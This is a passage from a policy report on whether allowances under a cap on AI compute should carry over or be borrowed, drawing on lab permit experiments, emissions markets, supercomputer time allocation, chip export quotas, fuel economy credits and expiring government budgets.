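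For compute, this counts against using the size of the stockpile as the only signal for stabilising prices. Developers may be saving for a large training run or because they expect a tighter cap, and the size of the stockpile doesn't show which. A regulator might still reduce supply when the stockpile is large, to prevent a jump in compute use, but Holt and Shobe didn't test whether this would work. Mihut tried a rule that adjusted the number of permits issued each period in response to past prices. It brought the average price closer to the target of 78, but prices were no steadier than with saving and borrowing alone.

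Recent research has concentrated on price controls. Cason, Stranlund and de Vries (2023) found that traders invested more in ways to cut pollution when there was a price floor. *Price-Responsive Allowance Supply in Emissions Markets* (Burtraw, Holt and colleagues, 2022) argues for auctions that sell more permits when prices are higher. Neither paper focuses on carryover.

### How AI differs from the laboratory markets

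The laboratory markets had six or eight traders, about as many as there are frontier AI developers. But no trader was dominant. The largest received 19% of the permits in Cason and Gangadharan's experiment and 21% in Mihut's, and both experiments had two firms of each type. Mihut chose this arrangement partly to prevent market power, so the results are weak evidence of what a developer with half the stockpile would do.

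The students could also adjust one unit at a time. A student who was two permits short could remove two more units of pollution at a slightly higher cost. A developer that is short of allowances for a training run may have to train a smaller model or postpone the run. It would probably value saving allowances more than the students valued saving permits, and its purchases could move the price more. Experimenters could test this by giving some traders a project that pays a large sum only if they use, say, 15 permits on it in a single period.

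Building a data centre takes years, so a developer has to decide how many chips to order long before it knows what allowances will cost. In Cason and Gangadharan's experiments on saving permits, and in Mihut's, traders made no long-term investments. They also earned nothing for finishing ahead of a rival, so the results can't show how much a race would reduce saving or increase borrowing.

Demand in these experiments went up and down but didn't grow. The closest they came to a market with increasing scarcity was the single cut in permits that Stranlund and colleagues made in 2011. If demand for compute kept outgrowing the cap, the stockpile could become far larger, relative to a year's issue, than in most of these experiments.

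Professional traders would probably make fewer simple mistakes than students, but the results on honesty are harder to apply to professionals. Cason describes an experiment with Raymond in which some students read that they were managing a fossil-fuel power station, while others read neutral instructions. The students in the power station group lied more, and the difference was as large as the effect of cutting the inspection rate from 50% to 25%. Cason recommends running more permit experiments with managers from the industries concerned.

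## What happened in emissions markets

Since the 1990s, governments have tried almost every rule for unused pollution allowances, from expiry within a year to saving without limit. Unlike the students in the laboratory, the companies in these markets had real plants to run and large sums at stake. But nobody changed the carryover rule while holding everything else fixed, and each crash or spike in prices had other causes too, such as a recession, a power shortage or a badly chosen cap.

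| Market | Unused allowances | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| EU carbon, 2005–07 | Expired at the end of the phase | One year ahead, in practice |
| Southern California nitrogen oxides, from 1994 | Expired after 12 months | None |
| US sulphur dioxide, from 1995 | Saving without limit | None |
| EU carbon, from 2008 | Saving without limit | One year ahead, within a phase |
| North-eastern US nitrogen oxides, from 1999 | Saving, at a discount when the stockpile is large | None |
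| South Korea carbon, from 2015 | Saving limited by a company's sales | A limited share of each year's emissions |
| China carbon, from 2021 | Saving limited by a company's sales, since a 2024 rule | One emergency advance |

### Expiry and Europe's price collapse

The European Union's carbon market began with a trial phase from 2005 to 2007. Companies could save allowances from one year of the phase to the next but could not take any into the second phase, which began in 2008. Governments had issued more allowances than companies needed. Chassagneux and colleagues write that the price fell to zero once the surplus became clear.

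The price of trial-phase allowances fell because there was a surplus, and it fell almost to zero because they could not be used after the phase ended. At the end of 2007, buyers were paying more than €20 for an allowance valid from 2008 and only a few cents for a trial-phase one, although both covered one tonne of carbon dioxide. If companies could have carried the old allowances forward, they would have had no reason to sell them so cheaply.

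However, carryover would also have moved the whole surplus into the second phase and pushed prices down there. Expiry wasted allowances, but it kept a mistake in the first cap from loosening the second. A compute regulator with no reliable record of what developers use could easily make the same mistake when setting its first cap. It would therefore have a good reason to let allowances from a trial period expire, even if it planned to permit carryover later.

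### Expiry and California's price spike

Southern California's Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM) began in 1994 and covered emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, from about 360 factories, refineries and power stations. Its allowances, called credits, lasted 12 months, and companies could not save them for later use, according to Wyman's *RECLAIM* (2007).

Credits for the year 2000 sold for an average of $4,284 a ton in 1999, according to the *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001) by South Coast AQMD, the regional air regulator. The report gives two averages for the first ten months of 2000, $39,000 and $45,000 a ton. Power companies had received about 14% of the credits for 2000 but bought 67% of those sold that year with a December expiry date.

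Their sudden demand had several causes besides the credit rules. In a 2002 evaluation based largely on interviews with more than 20 people involved in the market, the EPA, the US environmental regulator, describes a surge in electricity demand and a drought that cut hydropower from the north-west. Power companies brought old, dirty boilers back into use. California had also just deregulated its electricity market, which paid every generator the price of the highest accepted bid, so power companies could pass the cost of credits on to customers. *California RECLAIM's market failure*, a peer-reviewed study, also lists manipulation by brokers among the unpredictable causes, but it blames design flaws that the regulator could have foreseen as well.

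RECLAIM also had a market for sulphur oxides, which helps to separate these causes. It used the same kind of one-year credits, but power companies took no part in it, and prices stayed between about $1,500 and $3,000 a ton from 1996 to 2000. One-year credits therefore didn't cause a spike on their own, but they left companies with no reserve when demand jumped.

With unlimited carryover, the first year alone could have added enough credits to that reserve to cover a full year at the final cap. South Coast AQMD's figures show that companies received credits for 41,428 tons of nitrogen oxides in 1994 and emitted 25,314. The unused 16,114 tons exceeded the 12,395 tons that the regulator originally planned to issue for 2003.

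Carryover would also have changed companies' behavior from the start. The EPA found that credits for the current year cost only $26 a ton in 1994 and $451 in 1998, so many companies bought credits and put off installing pollution controls. If a 1994 credit had remained valid in 2000, few owners would have sold it for $26, and the higher early price would have given companies a reason to install controls sooner. Expiry contributed to the low early prices as well as to the shortage that followed. But carryover would also have let companies emit those 16,114 tons later, perhaps in a single smoggy summer.

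RECLAIM had the staggered June and December expiry dates that experimenters had tested in the laboratory, and companies could buy either type of credit. This didn't prevent the spike, because power companies also bought 60% of the June 2000 credits sold that year. Staggering expiry dates can spread out a rush before a deadline, but it can't make up for a shortage that lasts through both dates.

The regulator responded in 2001 by taking large power stations out of the normal market and charging them $7.50 a pound, or $15,000 a ton, for emissions above their allocation. By the time of the EPA's evaluation, credits cost less than this fee. Some companies complained that the change made planning harder and damaged their trust in the regulator. A compute regulator without a stockpile of allowances to absorb a shock might face similar pressure to exempt its largest buyers.

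### Unlimited saving in the Acid Rain Program

The US Acid Rain Program is the best test of unlimited saving. It began in 1995 with the largest and dirtiest coal-fired power stations, and in 2000 it tightened the limits and extended them to nearly all fossil-fuel stations. Companies could save allowances but not borrow them, and they knew years ahead that allowances would become scarcer.

*The Efficiency and Robustness of Allowance Banking in the U.S. Acid Rain Program* (Ellerman and Montero, 2005) reports that companies saved 11.65 million allowances in the program's first five years, 30% of those issued. The cap required them to cut about 10 million tons of sulphur dioxide over that time, and they cut about 21 million. Saving therefore roughly doubled the early reduction in pollution, in exchange for higher emissions later.

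Many observers, including Ellerman and Montero themselves at first, thought that companies had saved too much. To check, the two economists worked out how much a cost-minimising industry would have saved. They assumed that the cost of removing one more ton rises in proportion to the tons already removed. If the price of an allowance grows at the interest rate, the yearly cut in emissions must then grow at the same rate:

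cut in year t = cut in year T × e^(−r(T − t))

T is the year in which the saved allowances run out. If the interest rate, r, is 4%, the industry should cut emissions 67% as much ten years before T as in year T. For years before 2000, the model lowers each year's cut to 83% of what it would otherwise be, because fewer power stations took part. By year T, the industry must have used every allowance issued since 1995, and its yearly emissions must equal the cap.

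The interest rate depends on how risky allowances are to hold. Ellerman and Montero found almost no relationship between monthly returns on allowances and returns on US shares, so they used the rate on safe government bonds, about 3.5% after inflation in the mid-1990s. Assuming companies expected their emissions without the programme to grow by 0.65% a year, actual savings up to 1999 closely followed the model's path for a 4% rate. They conclude that saving was reasonably efficient.

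The test was fairly forgiving, because companies could have saved a good deal more or less than they did and still passed. The paper treats growth rates from zero to 1.25% as plausible, and at 4% interest its formula implies efficient stockpiles of roughly 9 million to 14 million allowances.

After 2000, companies used up their savings more slowly than the model predicted.

| Saved allowances used (millions) | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | All three years |
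|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 1.71 | 1.60 | 1.48 | 4.79 |
| Prediction after interest rates fell | 1.71 | 1.43 | 1.21 | 4.35 |
| Actual use | 1.25 | 1.06 | 0.90 | 3.21 |

Lower interest rates explain part of the gap. Ellerman and Montero attribute the rest to a change in expectations, which they could not observe directly. They estimate that without the programme, emissions would have grown by 1.63% a year since 1993, faster than almost anyone had forecast. High natural gas prices made coal more attractive, and politicians had begun to propose a much tighter cap.

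In 2004 the government proposed a rule that would cut the sulphur dioxide cap by about two-thirds, in two steps from 2010. Allowance prices tripled that year, although the existing cap had not changed. Companies could save their allowances for the tighter years, so an expected shortage raised the price immediately, as the theory of saving predicts. After a court rejected the rule in 2008 and its replacement required new allowances, the old ones became almost worthless. Saved allowances therefore protected companies against ordinary shortages but could lose their value when the law changed.

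### Europe's surplus and the reserve built to shrink it

From 2008, companies in the European carbon market could save allowances without limit, including from one phase to the next. The financial crisis then cut industrial production, and companies also covered some of their emissions with cheap credits from projects abroad. By 2013 the surplus had reached about 2.1 billion allowances, more than the market's annual emissions.

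The price stayed below €10 for most of the time from 2012 to 2017. The recession, the foreign credits and a cap that didn't account for either created the surplus, and carryover made it last for years. Carryover also kept the price above zero at the end of 2012, even though the second phase ended with far more spare allowances than the trial phase had.

The EU responded with the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019. Each year the European Commission counts the allowances in circulation. It holds some back from future auctions if there are too many, and releases some from the reserve if there are too few. According to Chassagneux and colleagues, the reserve began with 900 million allowances that the EU had withheld from auctions between 2014 and 2016.

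Under the EU's 2023 version of the rules, the Commission withholds 24% of the allowances in circulation when there are well above 833 million. It releases 100 million when the number in circulation falls below 400 million. Since 2023 it has also cancelled allowances in the reserve above a certain amount, which lowers total emissions instead of only delaying them.

By the end of 2023 the surplus had fallen to about 1.1 billion. The price had risen from under €10 in 2017 to around €80 in 2022, but the reserve was only one reason. The EU had also adopted a stricter climate target for 2030, and a shortage of natural gas had led power companies to burn more coal.

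### Flow control for a large stockpile

A group of north-eastern US states took a different approach in their market for nitrogen oxides, the NOx Budget Program, which began in 1999 and applied during the summer smog season. The federal government did not impose it. As Farrell, in *The NOX Budget*, explains, the states developed a common model rule together. Companies could buy, sell and save allowances, according to the EPA (2016), but a provision called flow control reduced the value of some saved allowances when the stockpile grew large. It worked as follows:

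1. The regulator added up the saved allowances in all accounts. Suppose there were 250.
2. It compared the total with 10% of the coming season's issue. If the issue was 1,000, the threshold was 100. Below the threshold, every saved allowance covered one ton as usual.
3. Above the threshold, the regulator divided the threshold by the stockpile. Here the result is 100 / 250, or 0.4.
4. Each company could use that fraction of its own savings at full value. If it used more, it had to surrender two saved allowances for each further ton.

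A company with 50 saved allowances could therefore use 20 at full value, while the other 30 would cover only 15 tons. The discount applied only when the company used its saved allowances, so if it needed just 20 that season, it lost nothing and could keep the other 30 until a year when the stockpile was smaller.

The fraction depended on everyone's savings, so a company could not know in advance what its own savings would be worth. A company with a small reserve lost value because others had saved heavily. If a compute regulator copied the rule, developers might also evade it. A developer that wanted to use all its savings could temporarily take over the savings of another that wanted to use none. With 100 allowances in its account instead of 50, it could use 40 at full value and then return the other developer's 50. To prevent this, the regulator would need to count each account's savings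 before developers could move allowances between accounts.

Flow control and the European reserve both respond to the number of saved allowances, but they affect different companies. The table applies each market's percentages to a hypothetical compute market in which the regulator issues 1,000 units a year and developers have saved 1,500.

| Rule | Compute that savings can cover | New issue | Most that developers can use in one year |
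|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited carryover | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| European-style reserve, withholding 24% | 1,500 | 640 | 2,140 |
| Flow control, 10% threshold | 800 | 1,000 | 1,800 |

The reserve leaves saved allowances untouched but reduces the number of new ones, which makes the saved allowances more valuable and puts newcomers without any at a disadvantage. Flow control burdens savers who want to use many allowances at once, so it is the better fit if large developers hold most of the stockpile or if the danger is sudden peaks in compute. Neither rule sets a firm limit on a peak, since a larger stockpile still allows more use.

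### Limits tied to sales in South Korea and China

South Korea opened its carbon market in 2015 and soon had a shortage of sellers, because companies with spare allowances preferred to keep them in case later allocations were tight. Companies that were short struggled to buy any. The government then limited the allowances a company could save to a multiple of its net sales (the amount it sold minus the amount it bought), so a company had to sell some allowances before it could save any.

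The limit brought allowances onto the market, but it also forced companies to sell when few others wanted to buy. Prices fell, partly because industrial output was weak. In 2023 the government raised the multiple from one to three, and it has since loosened the limit again.

China's national market opened in 2021 with power companies only. Its allowances at first had no expiry date, and many companies kept theirs. Under a rule announced in 2024, a company can convert old allowances into 2025 ones, up to 10,000 tonnes plus 1.5 times its net sales of allowances.

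The arithmetic is simple. If a company has s spare allowances and may save m times its net sales, the most it can save is

s × m / (m + 1)

A developer with 30 spare units would have to sell 15 to save 15 under a multiple of one. Under China's multiple of 1.5, ignoring the basic 10,000 tonnes, it would sell 12 and save 18, and under a multiple of three it would sell 7.5 and save 22.5.

The rule would work badly for compute because it would block the saving that large training runs require while letting well-supplied companies stockpile allowances. A developer that buys extra allowances over two years for one large run has no net sales, so it could save nothing. A developer that receives far more than it needs could sell part of the excess and keep the rest. A fixed basic amount, like China's 10,000 tonnes, would help only if it were large compared with the allowances a training run needs.

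### Who borrowed and whether they paid it back

Most of the evidence on borrowing comes from Europe, where lawmakers did not set out to allow it. Companies can cover one year's emissions with the next year's free allowances because those allowances arrive before the deadline for covering the first year. The exception is the last year of each phase, which companies cannot cover with allowances from the next phase.

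Borri and colleagues use those phase endings to see who had been borrowing. They look at companies whose free allowances covered most, but not all, of their emissions. In a normal April in the third phase or the early fourth, fewer than one in five of these companies were net buyers. In April 2013 and April 2021, when they could no longer borrow, more than two in five were. Their purchases also rose from less than half of their shortfall to 90–100% of it. Companies with larger shortfalls did not show this pattern.

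This suggests that companies with small shortfalls routinely covered them with the next year's allowances and bought what they owed when the phase ended. Nearly all companies met their obligations, so the debts appear to have been repaid. Companies had a strong reason to repay, because those that didn't were fined €100 for every missing tonne and still had to hand over the missing allowances. Borri and colleagues caution that other things also changed when each phase ended. In April 2013, for example, the new free allowances arrived late.

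Borrowing one year ahead can turn into borrowing for much longer. Suppose a developer receives 100 units every year and uses 110. It borrows 10 units from the second year's issue to cover the first year, then 20 from the third year's to cover the second. After five years it is 50 units behind. If the phase ends then, it has to buy all 50 at once, along with every other developer that has done the same. A compute regulator that wanted to allow only short delays would have to check periodically that developers had repaid everything they borrowed.

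South Korea explicitly allows borrowing. Companies could at first cover up to 10% of a year's emissions with allowances from the next year, and the government soon raised the limit to 20%. It later reduced the limit and tied it to past borrowing, so a company that borrows heavily in one year has a lower limit in the next. That rule would stop the kind of growing debt in the example above. The government recovers borrowed allowances by deducting them from the company's next allocation.

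China allowed borrowing as emergency relief for power companies that could not afford the allowances they needed for 2021 and 2022. Companies that were in financial difficulty and short by at least 10% could borrow up to half of the missing allowances from their 2023 allocations. These companies were the least able to repay, and repayment depended on their staying in business and receiving allowances for 2023. A similar policy for compute would risk the defaults described earlier.

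### The rush before the deadline

Many companies in Europe waited until April, the last month before the deadline, to buy allowances. They did so even though unlimited carryover should have let them buy whenever allowances were cheap and keep them until the deadline. In the trading study introduced in the section on economic theory, Borri and colleagues found that companies bought a net 197 million allowances in an average April.

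Borri and colleagues found that having the right number of free allowances often did not explain why a company rarely traded. Of the companies that made no trades in a given year, a quarter had free allowances for less than 75% of their needs, and another quarter had at least 37% more than they needed. Companies might also have rarely traded because they had saved enough allowances. Borri and colleagues argue against this explanation because a company that did not trade one year was 40 percentage points more likely not to trade the next. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, since a company with a large stockpile might have no need to trade for several years.

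Borri and colleagues ran a better test by comparing companies that were equally short of allowances. They used each company's past behaviour to estimate the chance that it would reach April without having traded. A company whose chance was 10% higher bought about 2.6% more allowances in April. Some companies evidently find it costly to follow the market, so they leave all their trading until the deadline.

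The cost of this delay is less clear. Borri and colleagues estimate that late buyers paid a total premium of about €5.7 billion, or 1.8% of the value of their trades, but this assumes that the rush causes the usual April price rise. In the sample used to fit their model, the price rose by an average of 6.9% in April, but with only 14 years of data, the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.5% to 16.3%. Most of the rise also came in the first half of the month, when companies' verified emissions became public, and the price did not fall back in the ten trading days after the deadline. Some of the rise was therefore probably a response to news about how scarce allowances were.

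In the three Aprils at the end of a phase, when companies could not use the next year's allowances, they bought about 175 million more than the model predicts from their shortfalls. This rough comparison suggests that even informal borrowing greatly reduced the pressure to buy allowances at normal deadlines, while moving some of that pressure to the end of the phase.

### What carries over to compute

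The bookkeeping should work the same way for compute. If developers hold surplus allowances that are about to expire, the price will collapse, and if they can roll over yearly debts, some will. The size of the price movements is much harder to predict from emissions markets, because those had far more companies and much slower growth in demand.

Borri and colleagues study more than 10,000 companies, most of them too small to affect the price. RECLAIM is closer to a market for AI compute allowances, because it had about 360 sites and one industry that needed credits all at once. The buyers who caused its price spike were several power companies that together had about 14% of the credits. A single leading AI developer could easily have a larger share, so one decision to train a very large model might move the price as much as California's power shortage did.

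Large purchases would also reveal a developer's plans. Borri and colleagues find that when companies in the European market buy more than usual, prices tend to rise over the following months, and that only purchases by frequent traders predict this. Those companies probably know something about future demand that others don't. In a compute market with a handful of buyers, competitors could infer from a large purchase that a developer is planning a training run. A developer might prefer to save its own allowances if the register does not make its balance public.

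Demand for sulphur dioxide allowances grew by a percent or two a year. At the end of 1999, US power companies had saved allowances equal to about 1.2 times the next phase's yearly issue, and in Ellerman and Montero's model those savings last for more than a decade. Compute used for notable AI systems has grown much faster, about fourfold a year. Suppose a regulator issues 1,000 units a year, and developers want 1,000 this year and 4,000 next year. A stockpile 1.2 times the yearly issue would be used up covering 1,200 of the 3,000 missing units. In practice the price would rise and developers would spread their savings over a longer period, but the stockpile would still be small compared with the shortage.

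Fast growth also makes it harder to plan how many allowances to save. In the Acid Rain Program, companies' growth forecasts were off by about one percentage point a year, which was probably enough to change how quickly they used their saved allowances. A forecast of compute demand could be off by a factor of two within a year.

Compute allowances would probably be a riskier investment as well. Ellerman and Montero could use a low interest rate because the price of a sulphur allowance was almost unrelated to the stock market. The price of a compute allowance would depend heavily on enthusiasm for AI, and so would the developers' share prices and ability to raise money. Allowances would therefore tend to lose value just when their owners needed cash, which would make them poor insurance. Developers would want a higher return for holding them and would save less than the power companies did.

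Companies in pollution markets can also permanently reduce their need for allowances. When RECLAIM prices spiked, power stations and refineries applied to install equipment that removes nitrogen oxides, and the regulator expected prices to fall once the equipment was running. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is a more efficient algorithm. But a developer that can train the same model with half the compute may use the allowances it saves to train a better model, so efficiency gains might not ease a shortage of compute allowances in the same way.

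## Evidence from supercomputer time, chip export quotas, car credits and expiring budgets

Some other rationing schemes resemble a compute scheme more closely in some respects than emissions markets do. Supercomputer centres allocate computing time by the month, quarter or year. US chip export rules set ceilings that rose over several years. Car manufacturers earn and use fuel economy credits around occasional redesigns, and government agencies' budgets expire every September.

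### Supercomputer time that expires

Researchers apply for time on publicly funded supercomputers and usually receive it free, measured in core-hours (one processor core running for one hour). A supercomputing centre cannot store unused hours, so a project that skips March and does its work in April competes with everyone else's April work for the same machine.

Suppose a machine can do 1,000 units of work a month and ten projects each receive 100. Five of them use only half their time in March, so a quarter of the machine's capacity goes unused. If those five can carry the unused time over, the ten projects are entitled to 1,250 units in April, so 250 units of work have to wait.

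Under a compute cap, ten developers with 1,250 allowances could use all of them in one year if they had enough chips. The supercomputer centres' main reason for letting unused time expire therefore applies to compute allowances only when chips are scarce.

Sulis, a supercomputer at the University of Warwick, has the simplest rule. According to Sulis' *Account budgets*, each allocation period ends at midnight on the last day of a month, and projects lose any unused time. A job that has already started is allowed to finish after the deadline. A project can also start a large job when its balance is low but still positive, which can leave it with a large debt. A compute regulator that copied this last rule would let a developer begin a three-month training run with one allowance left. To prevent that, it could require the developer to hold allowances for the whole run before it starts.

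### Taking time back during the year

NERSC, the US Department of Energy's computing centre in Berkeley, California, also lets unused time expire. Most projects could not carry 2023 time into 2024, according to NERSC. NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* describes how the centre takes back some unused time during the first three quarters and returns it to a reserve for other projects. The aim is to keep the centre's main machine busy all year and shorten the queues later.

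Applicants estimate how much time they will use each quarter, and NERSC gives a formula for projects that fall behind:

time removed = 0.5 × (expected use − actual use)

A project with 1,000 hours for the year that expected to use 250 in the first quarter but used only 50 loses 100 hours.

NERSC counted how many projects were using their 2024 time on schedule. The last column shows the remaining projects, which were on course to use less than 90% of their time.

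| Date in 2024 | On course to use at least 90% of their initial award | Had already used 90% | On course to use less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 27.0% | 7.3% | 65.7% |
| 1 July | 36.3% | 14.1% | 49.6% |
| 1 October | 39.7% | 23.9% | 36.4% |

About two-thirds of projects were behind in April but only about a third in October, so many must have sped up. This fits a year-end rush, but it doesn't show how big the rush was, because the table counts projects rather than hours. NERSC's reductions may also have pushed some projects to use their time sooner.

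Measuring projects against their own plans suits irregular work better than expecting them to use the same amount every month. NLR, another US national laboratory, adopted this approach in 2021, partly because more users wanted different amounts in different quarters, according to its *Resource Allocation Reductions*. A compute regulator could do the same. A developer that planned a 60-unit training run for the last quarter would lose none of its allowance by waiting until then. If it had planned the run for the third quarter and started late, it would lose 30 units under NERSC's formula.

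Users could get around such a rule by planning all their work for the last quarter. NERSC says it will work with users and programme managers if estimates for the whole centre put too much work in one quarter. A compute regulator would find this harder, because developers might refuse to discuss their training plans or mislead competitors about them.

Some centres use fixed thresholds instead. Under ALCC, a US Energy Department programme that awards supercomputer time, projects could lose unused time on 1 November 2026 and again on 1 March 2027. DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information* gives these rates:

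| Date | Share of allocation used | Share of the unused balance removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2026 | Less than 10% | 25% |
| 1 November 2026 | 10% to 25% | 15% |
| 1 March 2027 | Less than 25% | 50% |
| 1 March 2027 | 25% to 50% | 25% |

A project that starts with 100 units and uses nothing before March keeps only 37.5, unless it gets an exemption. Thresholds also encourage waste, because a project just below one can protect its allowance by running pointless work. For example, a project that has used 24 of its 100 units by the start of November loses 11.4, but it would have lost nothing if it had used two more units, even on work it didn't need.

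Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago avoids this by treating its percentages as maximums and deciding each case in discussion with the researchers, as ALCF's *Pullback Policy* explains. That may work for scientists with free machine time, but AI developers would have far more money at stake in each decision and so would lobby harder.

EMSL, a laboratory in Washington state, gives each project its full allocation of computing time at the start. It then cancels unused time in blocks, but never cuts a project's balance below what would remain if the project had used its time evenly (EMSL's *Lack of Use*). A project can therefore do all its work in the first month without penalty, but one that waits until the last month loses most of its time. This encourages early use, which is the opposite of what a compute regulator would want if it aimed to discourage racing.

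### Using last month's or next month's share

RWTH Aachen University in Germany expects projects to use their computing time evenly from month to month, but lets them use time left over from the previous month or borrow from the next (Cramer, 2024, *Application for Computing Time*).

In a 2021 version of the rules, RWTH Aachen's *Resource contingents* gives the calculation. If Q is the monthly quota, the time still available in the current month is:

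3Q − last month's use − this month's use so far

Suppose a project receives 50,000 core-hours a month and uses none in January. In February it has 150,000 available, its shares for January, February and March. If it uses 120,000, it can use only 30,000 in March.

The formula has a flaw, because it looks back only one month and forgets older debts. If a project alternates between doing nothing and using as much as it can, it gets half as much again as its quota:

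| | January | February | March | April | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Most the formula allows after an idle January | 0 | 150,000 | 0 | 150,000 | 300,000 |

The newer rules in RWTH Aachen's *Computing Time Accounting* close this gap by limiting use over any three consecutive months to three times the monthly quota. Use in February, March and April could then total no more than 150,000. A compute regulator could avoid the flaw by keeping a running balance or by limiting use over every consecutive period, as with yearly averages.

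When a project at Aachen exceeds the limit, its new jobs go to the back of the queue. The university suspends new jobs only when a project uses more than six times its monthly quota in four weeks, and a project that uses more than double its total quota can't submit any more jobs. These rules suit a shared machine, because low-priority work uses hours that would otherwise be wasted, but they don't suit a cap meant to reduce danger.

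NHR@ZIB, a supercomputing centre in Berlin, allocates time by quarter. Unused time carries over once, to the next quarter, and a project that runs short can ask for time from its own future quarters (NHR@ZIB's *Compute Project*). After using its whole allocation, a project can make an emergency request for up to 10% more. At GWDG in Göttingen, large projects can also carry unused time over once, but small personal accounts reset each quarter (GWDG's *Accounting Core-h*). A compute scheme could similarly reserve carryover for large users, though small developers would need it more.

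None of this time moves freely between machines. At the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, applicants can state their needs in floating-point operations, which the centre calculates from each machine's theoretical peak speed. But it grants and counts core-hours separately for each type of machine, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Apply for computing time*. An allowance counted in operations would be more flexible, but its value would depend on how close a developer's code came to the chips' peak speed.

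Supercomputer users resemble AI developers in that they run large jobs at irregular times and often finish their preparations late. But they don't sell their computing time, and a centre can reassign unused time without causing harm. A compute regulator that reassigned unused allowances would push total use up to the full cap.

### Chip export quotas that added up

In January 2025, the US government published the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have limited how many advanced AI chips companies could send to most countries. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets the basic limit at the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips per country, or 100,000 for a government that signed an agreement with the United States. The limit would have applied to buyers without special approval in countries outside the group of close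 allies.

The country limit on chips was a total for three years starting in 2025, according to The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), and an annual review would have set the limits after 2027. A country could therefore buy its full amount in the first year, or buy nothing in 2025 and the full amount later in the period.

Approved companies had their own ceilings. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that a company based in a country outside the close allies could obtain up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years. The ceiling applied separately in each country and rose every quarter until 2027. The export-control agency, BIS, measured the chips in total processing performance (TPP), a unit of computing power. The table uses ceilings from IDSA's *Computational Resource Control* and converts them at the rate implied by the 320,000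 figure.

| Period | Ceiling on all purchases so far, in millions of TPP | Roughly equivalent advanced chips | Increase in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 | |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 50,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 50,000 |

As IDSA points out, the ceilings are cumulative. A company that had bought only 100,000 chips by the end of September 2026 could buy 170,000 in the next three months, although the ceiling rose by only 50,000. It could not use a later quarter's increase early. The rule therefore allowed carryover and banned borrowing, although its text mentions neither.

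A compute law could likewise cap each developer's total use since the start of the scheme. If the cap were 100 units by the end of the first year, 200 by the end of the second and 300 by the end of the third, a developer that used 70 in the first year could use 130 in the second. The regulator would only have to check one total per developer. But it could not easily discount old allowances or limit the stockpile, because unused allowances would not be tracked separately.

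Two other parts of the framework left nothing to carry over. Approved companies based in close allies could place up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing capacity in various other countries. Because this limit was a share of current capacity, any unused part did not add to the next year's limit. An exception for small orders allowed each customer about 1,700 advanced chips. IDSA describes this as a limit per calendar year, so a customer that ordered nothing one year would apparently have had the same limit the next.

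The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the framework, days before companies would have had to comply. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. There is therefore no record of whether companies would have saved their quotas for better chips or bought early in case the rules tightened.

The chip export quotas resembled a compute scheme in that buyers order chips for data centres in large, irregular batches. But the quotas limited hardware rather than the work done on it, as do the permits to build chips in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Carrying a quota forward would therefore have delayed all the work those chips could have done in the meantime.

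### Fuel economy credits and car redesigns

US fuel economy rules allow saving and borrowing over longer periods. The government sets a standard for the average miles per gallon of the vehicles a manufacturer sells each model year. The manufacturer earns one credit per vehicle for every tenth of a mile per gallon by which its fleet beats the standard. It can use the credits to cover a shortfall in the next five model years or the previous three. To rely on future credits, it has to give the regulator a plan showing how it will earn them.

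The long periods suit the industry because manufacturers redesign a car only every few years, and much of the improvement in fuel economy comes with the new design. Suppose a manufacturer sells 100,000 cars a year and the standard is 40 miles per gallon. Its cars average 38 for three years and, after a redesign, 42 for the next three. It is short by 2 million credits in each of the first three years and earns 2 million in each of the next three. Each later year's credits cover the shortfall from three years earlier. If the manufacturer could carry credits back only one year, it would never cover the 4 million missing from the first two years.

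Training runs are irregular too, but success can have the opposite effect on repayment. A redesigned car earns credits for as long as it sells well, and the carmaker can use them to repay what it borrowed. A training run uses up allowances, and if the model succeeds, customers' requests use still more. Under a limit on all compute, a developer that had borrowed for the run might find it harder to repay because the model was popular. Repayment would be easier under a limit that covered only research and training.

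Equal numbers of credits can represent different amounts of fuel. Raising a truck from 20 to 21 miles per gallon saves almost four times as much fuel per mile as raising a car from 40 to 41. When manufacturers sell credits or move them between their car and truck fleets, the regulator adjusts the number to preserve the fuel savings. It doesn't adjust credits that a manufacturer carries from year to year within one fleet. A compute regulator would have more reason to adjust for time, because algorithms improve quickly.

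Carmakers that didn't cover their shortfalls used to pay a fine, which Congress reduced to zero in July 2025. The law still requires standards, but the rules no longer give carmakers a reason to buy or save credits. If a government stopped enforcing a compute cap, anyone saving allowances would be hurt as much as if it had cancelled them.

### How people use a budget that is about to expire

Carryover matters more if developers would otherwise use surplus allowances on work of little value instead of leaving them unused. They might do this, as organisations often do with money that is about to expire. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) studied this in the US federal government, where most agencies lose unspent money for day-to-day programmes when the financial year ends on 30 September.

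In the basic version of Liebman and Mahoney's model, an agency has a budget B for a year with two halves. It chooses how much to spend in each half, x₁ and x₂, to maximise

α₁v(x₁) + E[α₂v(x₂)], with x₁ + x₂ no greater than B

Here v is the value of spending, which rises more slowly as the agency spends more. The α terms measure how useful spending is in each half, and the agency doesn't know α₂ until the second half begins. E is the expected value. The agency holds some money back in case an emergency comes later. If none comes, it spends the rest anyway, even on things worth less to society than they cost.

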